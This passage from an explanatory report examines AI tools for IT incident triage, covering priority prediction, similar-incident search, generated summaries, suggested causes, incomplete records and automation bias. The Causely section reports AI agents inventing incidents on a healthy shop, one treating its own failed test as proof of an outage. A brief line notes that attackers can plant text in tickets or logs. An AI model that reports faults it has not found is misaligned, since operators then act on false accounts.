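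A newer model would still lack context, which Rieger and colleagues regard as part of the explanation. Alerts rarely include how important the affected machine is to the organisation. IT tickets have a similar problem. In *TickIt* (2025), a language model decides which support tickets need escalation on the cloud platform Volcano Engine. Problems with similar descriptions can differ in severity depending on the product, and the model sometimes escalates tickets wrongly when the customer has not made clear which product has the fault. The designers therefore prompt the model to identify the product from the ticket. That step might well produce the wrong product at the bank, where the affected service is blank on most of the tickets.

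### How far people agree

A tool that matches the recorded priority 80 per cent of the time may be performing well if a second person would match it no more often. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2015) measures this kind of disagreement using duplicate bug reports from three open-source projects, OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. Users and developers often report the same bug more than once, and each reporter chooses a severity. In about 51 per cent of the groups of duplicates, the reports had different severities. A manual check of 437 groups found that about 95 per cent did describe a single problem, so mistaken matches explain little of the disagreement.

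The 51 per cent figure understates how often two randomly chosen reporters would agree, because a group of ten reports counts as inconsistent if even one reporter differs. Many reporters also have no training in assigning severity, unlike service desk staff with written criteria. When Tian and colleagues treated the software as one more assessor instead of assuming the human labels were correct, existing classifiers reached 77 to 86 per cent agreement with people.

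Other studies also found disagreement about priority and severity. For *Prioritising GitHub Priority Labels* (2024), three researchers sorted the names of labels that software projects use to mark priority. Their agreement was about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about medium and low priority, and the language models in the security study also had great trouble with the medium rank. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) found that different databases gave conflicting severities for the same security flaws. It also found that over 94 per cent of the 2,455 bug reports it examined had received a priority before Mozilla's security team assessed them. According to Tian and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of severity labels never change while people work on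 the bug.

None of these studies had service desk staff rank the same IT incidents, so they show only that disagreement about severity is common in related fields. A department also cannot take a benchmark from published tests of prediction tools. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) notes that these tests use different data and severity scales, so their scores are not comparable.

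A department can measure how often its agents agree by giving several of them the same few hundred old tickets, as they looked on arrival. It should correct the result for chance, because two agents who each rank 95 per cent of tickets P3 will agree on about 90 per cent of them even if they assign the ranks at random. The results also provide a fair baseline for judging the tool. A model that finds 16 of 20 major tickets is a clear improvement if staff recognise 12 on arrival, but not if they recognise 18. In the second case, the model may still be worth having if it catches the two that staff miss.

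However, agreement does not make a priority right. The bank's agents would probably agree on P3 for each of the fourteen tickets, and a well-calibrated model might give each a 1 per cent chance of being major, below the 2.4 per cent threshold. A simple rule could account for the number and timing of the tickets, for example by raising the impact to high when ten similar complaints arrive from at least three branches within half an hour. This rule would have taken effect by 09:10, but only if the software had recognised that "The application won't open" and "My computer won't take my password" were similar.

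## Similar-incident search, summaries and suggested causes

Similarity search compares tickets by meaning, so it may connect complaints worded as differently as those at the bank. Service desks use it to find past incidents that resemble a new ticket and to group new tickets that seem related. Many tools add a language model, which summarises the records or suggests a cause.

### How the search works

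The tool first converts each incident's text into an embedding, the list of numbers that newer routing tools also use. It then compares the new ticket's list with the list for every past incident, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in list a. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1, and unrelated texts close to 0.

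Some tools use related measures. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of how far engineers can trust suggested causes, ranked past incidents by a · b alone. RCACopilot, a system for Microsoft's email service, uses the straight-line distance between the two lists (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*). When every list has a length of 1, all three measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × similarity.

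The tool either shows the top few matches to the person assessing the ticket or puts them into a language model's prompt. RCACopilot gives GPT-4 a multiple-choice question listing five past incidents, each with a different kind of cause. The first option is "Unseen incident", for when none of the five fits. GPT-4 must choose one option and explain its choice.

RCACopilot also favours recent incidents:

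score = 1 ÷ (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × gap between the two dates)

Chen and colleagues had a good reason to favour recent incidents, because 93.8 per cent of the incidents that recurred in a year at the email service did so within 20 days. But if the gap is measured in days, the second factor is 0.74 for an incident from yesterday, 0.05 for one from ten days ago and 0.0025 for one from 20 days ago. A major incident from last year would have very little chance of reaching the top five, however closely it matched.

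### A close match with the wrong cause

Suppose the bank's tool looks for matches to the 08:40 ticket, from a cashier whose computer will not take a password. The numbers in a real embedding have no simple meaning, but three invented numbers per incident show how the ranking works:

| Incident | Password refused | Something stuck | Many branches | Similarity to new ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ticket, 08:40 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – |
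| Card terminal at one counter, closed after a restart | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Login service outage two years ago | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |

The card terminal incident ranks first because its symptoms were almost the same as those of this morning's fault. Its record lists one device, a low priority and a five-minute repair, which suggest a small local problem. The old login outage had the same cause as this morning's fault, but dozens of minor password tickets could easily push it out of the top five results.

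The outage ranks low partly because its record contains what engineers knew by the end, including which service had failed and how many branches had lost access, while the cashier's ticket contains only what one person could see at the start. The first ticket of a new outage may therefore look more like an old minor fault than like the record of the last outage.

A similarity score of 0.96 measures how alike the texts of two incidents are and does not mean a 96 per cent chance that they share a cause. As Chen and colleagues point out, incidents that set off the same type of alert have similar symptoms but may have different causes.

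Sometimes the archive contains no correct match. Of the 653 incidents at Microsoft's email service, 163, or about 25 per cent, had a new kind of cause. One example in the study resembles the failure at the bank. A configuration mistake replaced a valid certificate with an invalid one. The system could then no longer create the tokens that services needed, and several services reported outages. The tool needs a minimum score or an option such as "Unseen incident" so that it can report that nothing fits.

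The most useful matches that morning were several near-identical complaints from other branches, all less than half an hour old. The tool could have shown them to the assessor if it had searched open tickets as well as the archive.

### Grouping tickets into one incident

Grouping applies the same comparison to new tickets. A typical tool joins a ticket to an open incident if their similarity is above a threshold and they arrived within a set time of each other, such as an hour. Some tools also check the configuration database for dependencies between the affected services.

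Suppose that, at the bank, tickets with the same typical wording have a similarity of about 0.90, and tickets with different wordings about 0.60. The result then depends on the threshold. The last column applies the rule from the previous section, which raises the impact to high after ten similar complaints from at least three branches:

| Threshold | Groups | Effect of the ten-complaint rule |
|---|---|---|
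| 0.80 | Three, with 6, 5 and 3 tickets | None, so every ticket stays a P3 |
| 0.55 | One, with 14 tickets | The incident becomes a P1 |

The higher threshold could be worse than no grouping. Fourteen ungrouped tickets in a queue might make someone suspicious, whereas three groups look like three small faults that someone has already sorted out.

Grouping too many tickets together causes a different problem. At 09:20, builders cut the network line to a sixth branch, and two people there report, "It times out when I try to connect." The tool adds both tickets to the login incident, which already contains three with the same wording. When engineers repair the login service, the tool closes all sixteen tickets, and staff at the sixth branch have to report their fault again. A check on location might have prevented this, since none of the earlier tickets came from that branch. A stricter threshold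 would not have helped, because the wording was identical.

Groups can also drift if a tool adds a ticket whenever it resembles any single ticket already in the group. The first and last members may then have little in common. Two tickets can each have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to a third and as little as 0.28 to each other (2 × 0.80² − 1). Comparing each new ticket with the group's average reduces this effect.

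Monitoring software makes grouping more necessary, because when a shared component fails, everything that depends on it may raise alerts at once (an "alert storm"). Incident reports can multiply too. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected public reports from five cloud systems for *CloudIR-Bench* and had to remove duplicates, because a single fault could produce reports for several services. Where reports shared an incident number, they kept only the earliest. This suits a research collection, but a service desk that did the same would lose the number of reports, which is its best evidence of scale. A group on an agent's screen should at least show how many tickets it contains, how many places they came from and how fast the number is growing.

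Giving a language model more alerts can make its diagnosis less accurate. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models alerts from logs, performance measurements and traces (records of how requests pass between services). Leaving out the trace alerts often made the diagnoses more accurate, by up to about 7 percentage points. The trace alerts were numerous and mostly unhelpful, and they obscured rarer, more important alerts.

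Riddell and colleagues tested only one fault at a time. They acknowledge that real faults can overlap, and that a tool must then work out which alerts belong to which fault. Their results therefore do not show how often a tool would miss a fault like the cut line at the sixth branch.

### What a summary leaves out

Once an incident has dozens of tickets and notes, most people will read only the summary. RCACopilot prompts a language model for a summary of about 120 words that covers as much of the important information as possible. Chen and colleagues print one such summary with its source data. In that incident, a server could not look up the addresses of other machines because it had run out of network ports. The data listed 15,276 open connections of the relevant type, 14,923 of which belonged to one program. In the summary, the second figure became "the majority", and the last sentence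 suggested a problem with the email connection. An engineer who knew the normal number of connections could still have found the cause, but others might have started in the wrong place.

The summaries improved RCACopilot's predictions overall. The original data was hard to read and could exceed 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But such short summaries have to leave out most of the data, and they can easily omit any doubts recorded in it.

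At 11:30, for example, the bank's desktop analyst returns the 08:40 ticket to the service desk with a note: "Computer tests fine. Restarted it in case it was like the card terminal, no difference. Cashier thinks another branch has this too, haven't checked." A generated summary might read, "User could not sign in. Desktop support tested and restarted the computer and found no fault." This is accurate, but it leaves out the only remark that points to a larger incident. A model that has to select the important facts may well drop a cashier's unchecked suspicion.

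Other useful information is never written down. For example, two analysts may have mentioned similar calls only to each other. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk that InfoQ published in August 2026, Palcuie describes the same problem at Anthropic, where he is a reliability engineer. He uses the company's Claude models during outages and to draft the reviews that follow, based on chat messages and meeting transcripts. The drafts are readable and convincing, but Claude lacks some information, such as why a team never tested its backup database. Palcuie's team now instructs it to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is uncertain, and does not treat a review as official until people have dealt with every to-do. The to-dos cover only the doubts that Claude can detect, so someone who knows the system still has to check for anything else that is missing.

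Palcuie is most positive about summaries for shift handovers. The next engineer reads one paragraph, with links to the discussions, instead of 200 to 400 messages. The model has a fairly full record to summarise because engineers on call at Anthropic write down what they are doing and thinking in a shared channel as they work. Many service desks lack this habit, and a desk that does most of its work by phone would have a much smaller record.

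A summary with too little detail can also cause errors in the next tool that uses it. Tran and colleagues gave language models only a title and a short summary of each incident and asked them to suggest a repair. The researchers judged 278 of 375 suggestions wrong, and 177 of those contained factual errors. Many of these errors arose because the summary gave the model too little information.

### How often suggested causes are right

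Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well language models could suggest causes for thousands of incidents in 2023. They gave the models the description of a new incident, along with similar past incidents and their causes. GPT-4 was right in 43.4 per cent of cases, and older models in 22 to 31 per cent. GPT-4 also rated how closely each answer matched the cause engineers had found, so the figures depend partly on those ratings. The researchers set the pass mark for these ratings using a smaller set of answers that people had checked.

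RCACopilot had an easier task. It chose a category of cause instead of describing the cause, and it first collected logs and other data automatically. Its F1 score was 76.6 per cent with all incidents weighted equally, but 53.3 per cent with all categories weighted equally, which suggests that it did much worse on rare causes.

CloudIR-Bench, from October 2026, is the first public collection of incident reports for this kind of test. It contains 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Tran and colleagues removed sentences that gave away the cause, had GPT-4.1 shorten each report, and asked eight models to explain what had gone wrong. They then checked 375 answers by hand, covering 125 incidents and three of the best models:

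| Judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Right and precise | 7 |
| Right but missing details | 90 |
| Right, with some factual errors | 2 |
| Wrong, with factual errors | 84 |
| Wrong because of faulty reasoning | 73 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 103 |
| No cause given, for lack of evidence | 16 |

The 99 correct answers were 26.4 per cent of the total, and the three models were almost equally accurate. They named a cause in all but 16 cases, although a title and a short summary are often not enough to identify one. A person given the same two items might not have done much better, but the researchers did not test engineers for comparison. They also did not hand-check the answers from GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study.

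The study also shows why automatic scoring can mislead. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, a component that spreads traffic across servers. The model wrongly suggested a fault in a "backend service, API, or database", but its answer scored well for similarity to the correct one because both mentioned file uploads and users. Tran and colleagues explain that many causes take the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom. The models could copy A from the summary and score well even when B was wrong. At the bank, a model could do the same by suggesting that cashiers cannot sign in because of "an issue with the sign-in system".

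This also makes it hard to tell how much similar past incidents help. When the researchers added five of them to GPT-4.1's prompt, the score for similarity of meaning for its suggested causes rose from 81.66 to 82.42 for Azure and from 81.02 to 81.08 for Google Cloud. Scores for suggested repairs rose more. None of these scores measures whether more answers were right.

Riddell and colleagues gave their models much more information than a ticket contains: the alerts from a fault and a map of how the system's components depend on one another. They ran 300 faults through six models in different settings, 48,000 runs in all. Each run produced three ranked guesses, and a guess counted as right only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. These are the best results for each system:

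| System | Components | First guess right | One of three guesses right | Three random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | 24 | 31% | 36% | 6% |
| Online Boutique | 60 | 3.5% | 8.8% | 0.4% |

The models did much better than chance, but their accuracy fell sharply on the larger system, which had more components and more types of fault, though far fewer of both than a bank has. Letting the models investigate step by step, instead of giving them everything at once, rarely made them much more accurate and made the smallest ones considerably worse. All six were open models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

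Riddell and colleagues also used GPT-5 to look for reasoning errors in 3,073 of the runs. A model was at least 45 per cent less likely to be right if it settled on one explanation too early, repeated itself without progress, picked its evidence arbitrarily or ignored contradictory evidence. Harder faults may cause both the reasoning errors and the wrong answers, so this does not prove that correcting the reasoning would make the models more accurate.

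### An incident that did not exist

A tool may also report a cause when nothing is wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four AI agent setups on a demonstration online shop with 24 services. The study, from May 2026, evaluates the product of Causely, the company where all five authors work. The product maintains a live map of a system's dependencies and the likely causes of its faults.

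Each of the four setups answered six questions while the payment service was rejecting every transaction and three while the shop was healthy, once with Causely's product and once without, for 72 runs in total. Without the product, the agents answered 21 of the 24 questions about the real fault correctly. But when the shop was healthy, two of the setups each described a nonexistent incident in two of their three answers.

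One agent linked old connection errors to a restart 74 minutes earlier. Another tried to test the checkout service with a program that was missing from its working folder. It treated the failed test as proof that the service was not responding, then described the damage to several other services.

The wording of the questions made these mistakes more likely. Two of the three questions about the healthy shop stated that the checkout was producing errors, then asked for the cause or the extent. The third was neutral, asking whether there were any problems, and judging by the published accuracy figures, it accounted for at most one of the four false reports. The leading questions are realistic, because analysts often start from a user's claim that something has failed. A tool might therefore turn a mistaken ticket into a convincing false alarm.

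With Causely's product, the agents answered all 24 questions about the fault correctly and gave only one false report on the healthy shop. A map of the system may help because it gives an agent a basis for concluding that nothing is wrong. Without it, one agent averaged 348 seconds per question about the healthy shop and 92 seconds per question about the real fault.

The company's headline result is a rise in root-cause accuracy from 75 to 100 per cent, or from 9 to 12 right answers out of 12. The abstract presents this as a result for the active fault, but 4 of the 12 answers concerned the healthy shop. The study also used a single injected fault and reports no significance tests, so the result is weaker than it looks. The product also cut the average time per answer during the fault from about 73 seconds to 25.

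### Confidence in a suggested cause

If most suggested causes are wrong, staff need to know which ones are worth investigating. Zhang and colleagues designed PACE-LM to give each suggested cause a confidence score. GPT-4 first judges whether similar past incidents contain enough evidence to assess the new one, then rates how well they support the suggested cause. In both steps it writes several short analyses before scoring, and the system averages the scores. The system then converts the two averages into the confidence score, using a calculation the researchers tuned on incidents with known causes.

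They measured the result by its expected calibration error. This sorts suggestions into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. Suppose a tool gives 60 suggestions a confidence of 90 per cent and 36 of them (60 per cent) are right. It gives another 40 a confidence of 30 per cent and 12 of them (30 per cent) are right. The error is then:

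0.6 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.18

For GPT-4's suggestions, rating the cause alone gave an error of 0.261, which the full method reduced to 0.082. Judging the evidence first made a large difference because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when past incidents offered little guidance. At the bank, where the best match involves a card terminal, a tool without this step could give a wrong cause a high rating.

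The researchers also had people check the suggestions with a confidence above 80 per cent. These reviewers rated 86 per cent of them as clearly or very similar to the true cause, so a busy team could read only the high-confidence suggestions. But a calibration error is an average over many incidents, so a tool with a low error could still be badly overconfident about the few major incidents among them.

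### Reading logs and explaining them

Palcuie distinguishes gathering evidence, at which he considers Claude better than any person, from working out what the evidence means. One New Year's Eve, errors rose on one of Anthropic's models. Claude searched the logs and found that the failing requests contained exactly 22 images each and came from about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, most of which had not yet sent anything, and concluded that the cause was fraud. This changed who got involved, since Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as a software bug and would not have called in the account-abuse team that night.

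On another occasion, a new colleague who had not yet trained for on-call work gave Claude the logs from a series of crashes. Claude found the line of code where the program was failing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the same logs.

Claude did worse with a recurring fault in Anthropic's cache, which stores intermediate results so that the servers don't have to recompute them. When the cache fails, the servers have to repeat a lot of work. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear. Claude blamed a shortage of capacity each time and recommended more servers, although the real problem was the lost cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions can cover this fault, but Claude will still mistake correlation for cause in other situations. He adds that people also make this mistake, and that experience of earlier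 outages helps them consider other explanations.

He gives examples from only one company, without measurements, and he works for the firm that makes the model. However, he says that Claude cannot yet take over incident response, which suggests he is not simply promoting it.

People can declare a major incident without knowing its cause. Ontario's impact classes, for example, depend on the number of users affected. Claude's mistaken diagnosis of a capacity shortage pointed engineers to the wrong repair, but nobody could have mistaken the outage for a minor fault. At the bank, however, a suggestion that the problem resembles an old card-terminal fault could stop an analyst from checking whether other branches are affected. The bank could use the same kind of tool to count rejected sign-ins by branch in the login service's logs. That query should take seconds and would show the scale of the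 failure before anyone knew the cause.

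## Incomplete records and labels that feed back into the model

AI tools can use only what someone has recorded. Early in a major incident, that may be just a caller's complaint and the few fields a hurried agent filled in. These tickets later become training data, often with their early mistakes uncorrected.

### The first half hour

Four facts that would help people recognise a major incident are often missing from its first tickets:

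| Missing fact | Why it is missing | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Affected service | Users see an application fail, not the service behind it | Routing and finding related tickets |
| Number of users | Each caller knows about one desk or one branch | Judging impact |
| Recent changes | Another team made the change, and nobody has connected it with the fault | Finding the cause |
| Dependencies | The configuration database is out of date | Seeing that several failures have one cause |

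Rabobank, a Dutch bank, released its service desk records for the BPI Challenge (2014), a contest to analyse a company's process data. In a webinar for entrants, the bank's representative said that staff link an incident to a change only when they have proof that the change caused it. This avoids false links, but while the cause is still unknown, a tool that reads only the ticket has no record of a recent change that may have caused the incident.

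*Quality increases as the error rate decreases* (2022) attributes incomplete hardware and software inventories to fast-changing systems and temporary set-ups. It argues that staff may then overlook special cases at critical moments, but does not measure this.

These gaps are probably most common when calls pile up, because agents have less time for each one. A login outage may also lock agents out of the systems where they would look up the missing facts. *How Good is Your Data?* (Grispos, Glisson and Storer, 2019) offers some support for this from a large financial company in the UK. Five of the 15 people interviewed about security incidents said that staff did not always follow the process, and the reasons included a lack of time and people. The study did not compare busy periods with quiet ones, but a service desk could do so by counting blank fields hour by hour.

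### How a blank becomes a confident answer

Many models need a value in every field. Designers may replace a blank with the most common value or treat "unknown" as its own category. In both cases the model still returns a score, even if half of its input was missing.

Filling a blank field with its most common value gives a poor guess during an outage. If most tickets affect one user, the software changes a blank user count to 1, and the model uses that figure as if it were a real count.

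A separate "unknown" category can also distort the model's predictions if staff complete the records of major incidents afterwards. Suppose the affected-service field in a service desk's archive is blank on 30 per cent of ordinary tickets but only 5 per cent of major ones. A model trained on that archive would divide the odds of a major incident by six (30 ÷ 5) when the field is blank. But major tickets may have more blanks than ordinary ones when they arrive. At the bank in the running example, the field was blank on nine of the fourteen major tickets, or 64 per cent. At that rate, a blank should roughly double the odds (64 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.1).

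Take a ticket that would have a 3 per cent chance of being major if the model ignored the blank, and the threshold of 2.4 per cent from the section on priority:

| What the model learned from | Chance of a major incident | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed records | 0.5% | No |
| Records as they looked on arrival | 6.2% | Yes |

The first model assigns a 99.5 per cent probability that the ticket is ordinary. A test on completed records would not reveal the problem, because the blanks in those records follow the pattern that the model learned. The desk can train and test on tickets as they looked on arrival only if it has kept those versions.

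Default values are harder to detect than blanks. According to Rabobank's *Quick reference BPI Challenge 2014* (2014), each call record has a "knowledge document", which supplies default values, the category, and the questions an agent uses to identify the affected item and judge impact and urgency. If an agent picks the document for forgotten passwords during a login outage, several fields could be wrong but consistent with one another. A model may well treat that consistency as strong evidence.

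Other software also carries early values forward. Micro Focus' *Incident Management form details* describes a required "affected service" field that the product fills from the earlier call record. In BMC's *Field mappings for incidents in ServiceNow ITSM*, the minimum fields for an automatically created incident already have default values. A required field will therefore contain a value, but that value may be wrong.

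A language model might work out the missing service from the ticket's text. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, tested six models on a related task. With two examples in the prompt, every model extracted the correct service name from all 150 Amazon reports. On 95 Microsoft Azure reports, which were longer on average, five of the models were correct for only 56 to 67 per cent, with or without examples. The test required an exact match, so some errors may be small differences in wording.

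These were public reports about known incidents, whereas a cashier's ticket may not contain the answer. If the model guesses anyway, the agent sees a mistake that looks like data instead of an obvious blank. The models that Tran and colleagues tested on short incident summaries likewise named a cause in nearly every case. Attackers can also mislead these tools by planting text in tickets or logs.

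### How much is missing

*Data-Driven Application Maintenance* (2018), a report on building a ticket-handling system, describes industry data as "either very noisy or very sparse". Grispos and colleagues measured the gaps in all 188 investigation records in the financial company's security incident database. Each record had 22 fields, and only one record was complete. These are some of the results:

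| Field | Records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Incident cause | 82% |
| Incident type | 77% |
| Incident location | 52% |
| Initial impact assessment | 36% |
| Duration | 13% |

Staff recorded the cause more than twice as often as the initial impact, although people need the impact to decide whether an incident is major. The researchers counted a field as complete if it contained anything, so these figures overstate the amount of usable data. Staff had recorded possible data loss under at least six incident types, including "loss of data" and "email to the wrong person". The records date from 2013 or earlier and concern security, so the percentages may not apply to a service desk today.

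Rabobank's public log of 46,616 incidents is closer to the subject. The bank's representative at the BPI Challenge said that a blank affected item meant the operator had not entered one. Agents also had to link later calls to an existing incident by hand. He thought this was probably why the recorded number of related calls did not always match the number of links.

The links between an incident and its related calls and emails can contain most of the evidence of its scale. *Interest-Driven Discovery of Local Process Models* (2017) examined 89 Rabobank incidents with the same closure code and the same recorded cause. One incident accounted for 1,164 of the 1,262 related calls and emails. Without the links, its record could have looked much like the other 88. A model trained on one row per incident would also give it no more weight than any of the others.

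Another public log, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Incident management process enriched event log* (2019), covers 24,918 incidents at an IT company. Staff did not have to enter the affected item, and the log omits the ticket text. Do Amaral, Fantinato and Peres, who created the log, explain in *Attribute Selection with Filter and Wrapper* that fields change and new ones appear as work proceeds. Half the incidents had up to five updates, and one had 58.

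A model trained on finished records can therefore use information that nobody has at triage. Mulyati, Stiawan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Incident Resolution Time in IT Service Management via Lifecycle Feature Aggregation*, used the same kind of log to predict how long incidents would take to resolve. Their best model explained 83 per cent of the variation in resolution time with summaries of each incident's whole history, compared with 54 per cent without them. The most useful inputs included the total numbers of updates and reassignments, which are unknown when a ticket arrives. The results also need caution because the study describes the data as a university's cybersecurity records, while the repository attributes the log to an IT company.

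Volvo IT's *VINST data set* (2012), a guide to the log that the company released for an earlier BPI Challenge, shows a similar problem. The log's impact column contains each ticket's latest impact rating, so a model trained on a ticket's first few rows could receive a judgement that staff made days later.

The instructions that tools consult can also have gaps. Vieyra, in *LLMs in Network Operations*, describes a system that used a language model to help diagnose 132,096 network faults. Mobile radio and power faults made up 72 per cent of cases and received a moderately larger share, 89 per cent, of the 174 updates to the system's playbooks (the reference instructions for each kind of fault). But faults in fibre broadband and cable television had only generic playbooks for weeks, and no alert was raised about this. The system also gave confidence scores of 0.80 or more to some cases that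 it had set aside for human review.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one author's forum post about one operations centre, and nobody appears to have checked it independently. The forum, LessWrong, automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models. The uneven coverage is still plausible, since staff have more reason to write instructions for faults they see every day.

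### How recorded priorities become wrong

*Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) found that about 9 per cent of resolved software bug reports, and up to 30 per cent in some organisations, did not name the person responsible. Very few lacked a priority, but the recorded priorities were not necessarily correct.

Some errors come from haste. At Rabobank, agents estimated impact and urgency during the first contact, when the caller might know of only one affected computer. Other errors come from default values, which an agent under pressure may leave unchanged.

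Deadlines also give staff a reason to lower an incident's priority, since lower-priority incidents are allowed more time. Volvo IT's guide reports that some staff falsely marked incidents as waiting for the user because this stopped the clock that measured resolution time. The guide describes this as a breach of company guidelines but does not give its frequency. This is evidence that staff altered records to meet targets, but not that they lowered priorities.

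Volvo IT's own rules made its priorities hard to learn from as well. If staff did not handle an incident in time, its priority had to rise, so a high priority could reflect a late ticket rather than a serious fault. Impact could never rise automatically. During a major incident, urgency and priority did not have to follow any rules. This freedom is sensible for people who are busy restoring a service, but the most important examples in the archive may have the least consistent labels as a result.

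Staff correct few of these errors after an incident is closed. Rabobank's operators had to record which item had caused the failure before they closed an incident, but the bank's guide does not require them to check the priority. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) found that staff never reopened about 95 per cent of the bank's incidents. This is mostly good news, because staff reopened incidents when a repair had failed, but it also gave them few chances to notice a wrong priority. The UCI log has a field that shows whether someone double-checked the priority. A department with such a field could train a model on the checked tickets alone, if they include enough major incidents.

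Even when staff recognise a major incident, the tickets linked to it can keep the wrong priority labels. Suppose someone at the bank realises at 12:50 that the fourteen tickets describe one fault. The incident manager opens a new P1 record, links the fourteen to it and declares a major incident. Everyone now works from the new record, and nobody edits the old tickets. The archive ends up with one P1, which an engineer described after the cause was known, and fourteen P3s in the cashiers' own words. The next time a cashier writes, "The application won't open", a model trained on this archive has several more examples in which that complaint was a P3.

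### When errors return as training data

If a tool sets the priority and nobody changes it, its output becomes the recorded priority. The next version of the model then learns from that record.

A simple calculation shows how errors could build up. Let *a* be the share of major incidents that the model misses through its own error, even with correct training data. Let *c* be the share of all its misses that staff correct in the records. If the current model misses a share *m*, then (1 − c) × m of the major incidents enter the next training set as ordinary ones. Assume that the next model repeats all of these errors and adds its own:

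next miss rate = a + (1 − c) × m

The rate stops changing when the next miss rate equals the current one:

m = a + (1 − c) × m

m = a ÷ c

With *a* at 10 per cent, the results depend heavily on how many misses staff correct:

| Version of the model | Misses if staff correct half | Misses if staff correct a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% |
| Third | 17.5% | 23.1% |
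| Fifth | 19.4% | 30.5% |
| Long run | 20% | 40% |

Doubling *c*, the share of misses whose records staff correct, has the same long-run effect as halving the model's own error. If staff notice an outage and repair the service but leave the tickets as P3s, the miss does not count towards *c*, and the next model still learns the wrong label.

The department's own statistics would show only part of the decline. Suppose there are 20 major incidents a month and staff correct a quarter of the misses. In the long run, the model catches 12 and misses 8, of which staff correct 2. The other 6 stay in the archive as ordinary incidents. Only 14 incidents are therefore recorded as major, and the model caught 12 of them, so its recall appears to be 86 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent (12 of 20).

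This toy model is not a forecast. It assumes that *a* and *c* stay constant, that each training set replaces the previous one, and that every uncorrected miss causes exactly one more miss in the next version. The last assumption is the least realistic. An AI model trained on seven login outages with the right label and three with the wrong one may still recognise the next outage. If nearly all the early tickets from such outages carry the wrong label, it may miss every later one. Keeping older data with correct labels would slow the decline.

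Measuring *c* requires someone to look for errors that nobody has reported. In Vieyra's system, only 65 of 4,485 feedback records were human corrections, and the rest came from tickets the software closed automatically under SLA rules. Vieyra suggests that operators trusted the system even in doubtful cases, but an automatic closure does not show that anyone looked at the diagnosis. The figure also does not give a value for *c*, because the number of wrong diagnoses is unknown. A department that counted every uncorrected record as correct would add the other 4,420 to its training data without knowing how many were wrong.

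## How a suggestion changes the assessor's judgement

Most AI tools at a service desk only make suggestions, and the departments that install them count on staff to correct the wrong ones. But seeing a suggestion may change how staff judge a ticket. Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion, or failing to act because it made none, without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem that the tool did not flag.

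Two related effects are anchoring (staying too close to a value already on the screen) and complacency (checking a tool less because it is usually right). Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. The terms still overlap. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

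The strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A measurement from one workplace is therefore a poor estimate for another.

### Following a wrong suggestion

If an analyst at the bank trusts the match between the 08:40 ticket and the old card-terminal incident, they restart the cashier's computer, leave the ticket at P3 and don't ask whether other branches have the same problem.

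The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Doubt is also harder to notice in written advice. Reed, who manages incidents at the financial technology company Chime, points out in the 2026 talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* that engineers can hear how sure a colleague is from their tone, whereas AI output sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

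Reed also describes a case from IT operations, which he collected from other incident specialists. During an incident, responders asked an AI tool to translate some code from Java to Go. They used the tool because they knew very little Go, which also made its output hard for them to review. The new code caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the whole incident two to three times as long, but he says he can't prove it.

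Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, summarises a controlled experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for moisture damage. Correct AI recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of being right to 91 per cent. Incorrect recommendations made participants significantly less accurate.

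### A trial with security analysts

The controlled evidence closest to IT triage comes from Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the study, 167 security analysts from outside the company each labelled 25 real emails as malicious or harmless.

The AI agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two to every queue: one malicious email labelled "harmless" and one harmless email labelled "malicious", each with a plausible justification. A control group of 52 analysts worked without the AI agent, and 56 saw its verdicts and reasons. Another 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that it existed, so Bono could separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of advice.

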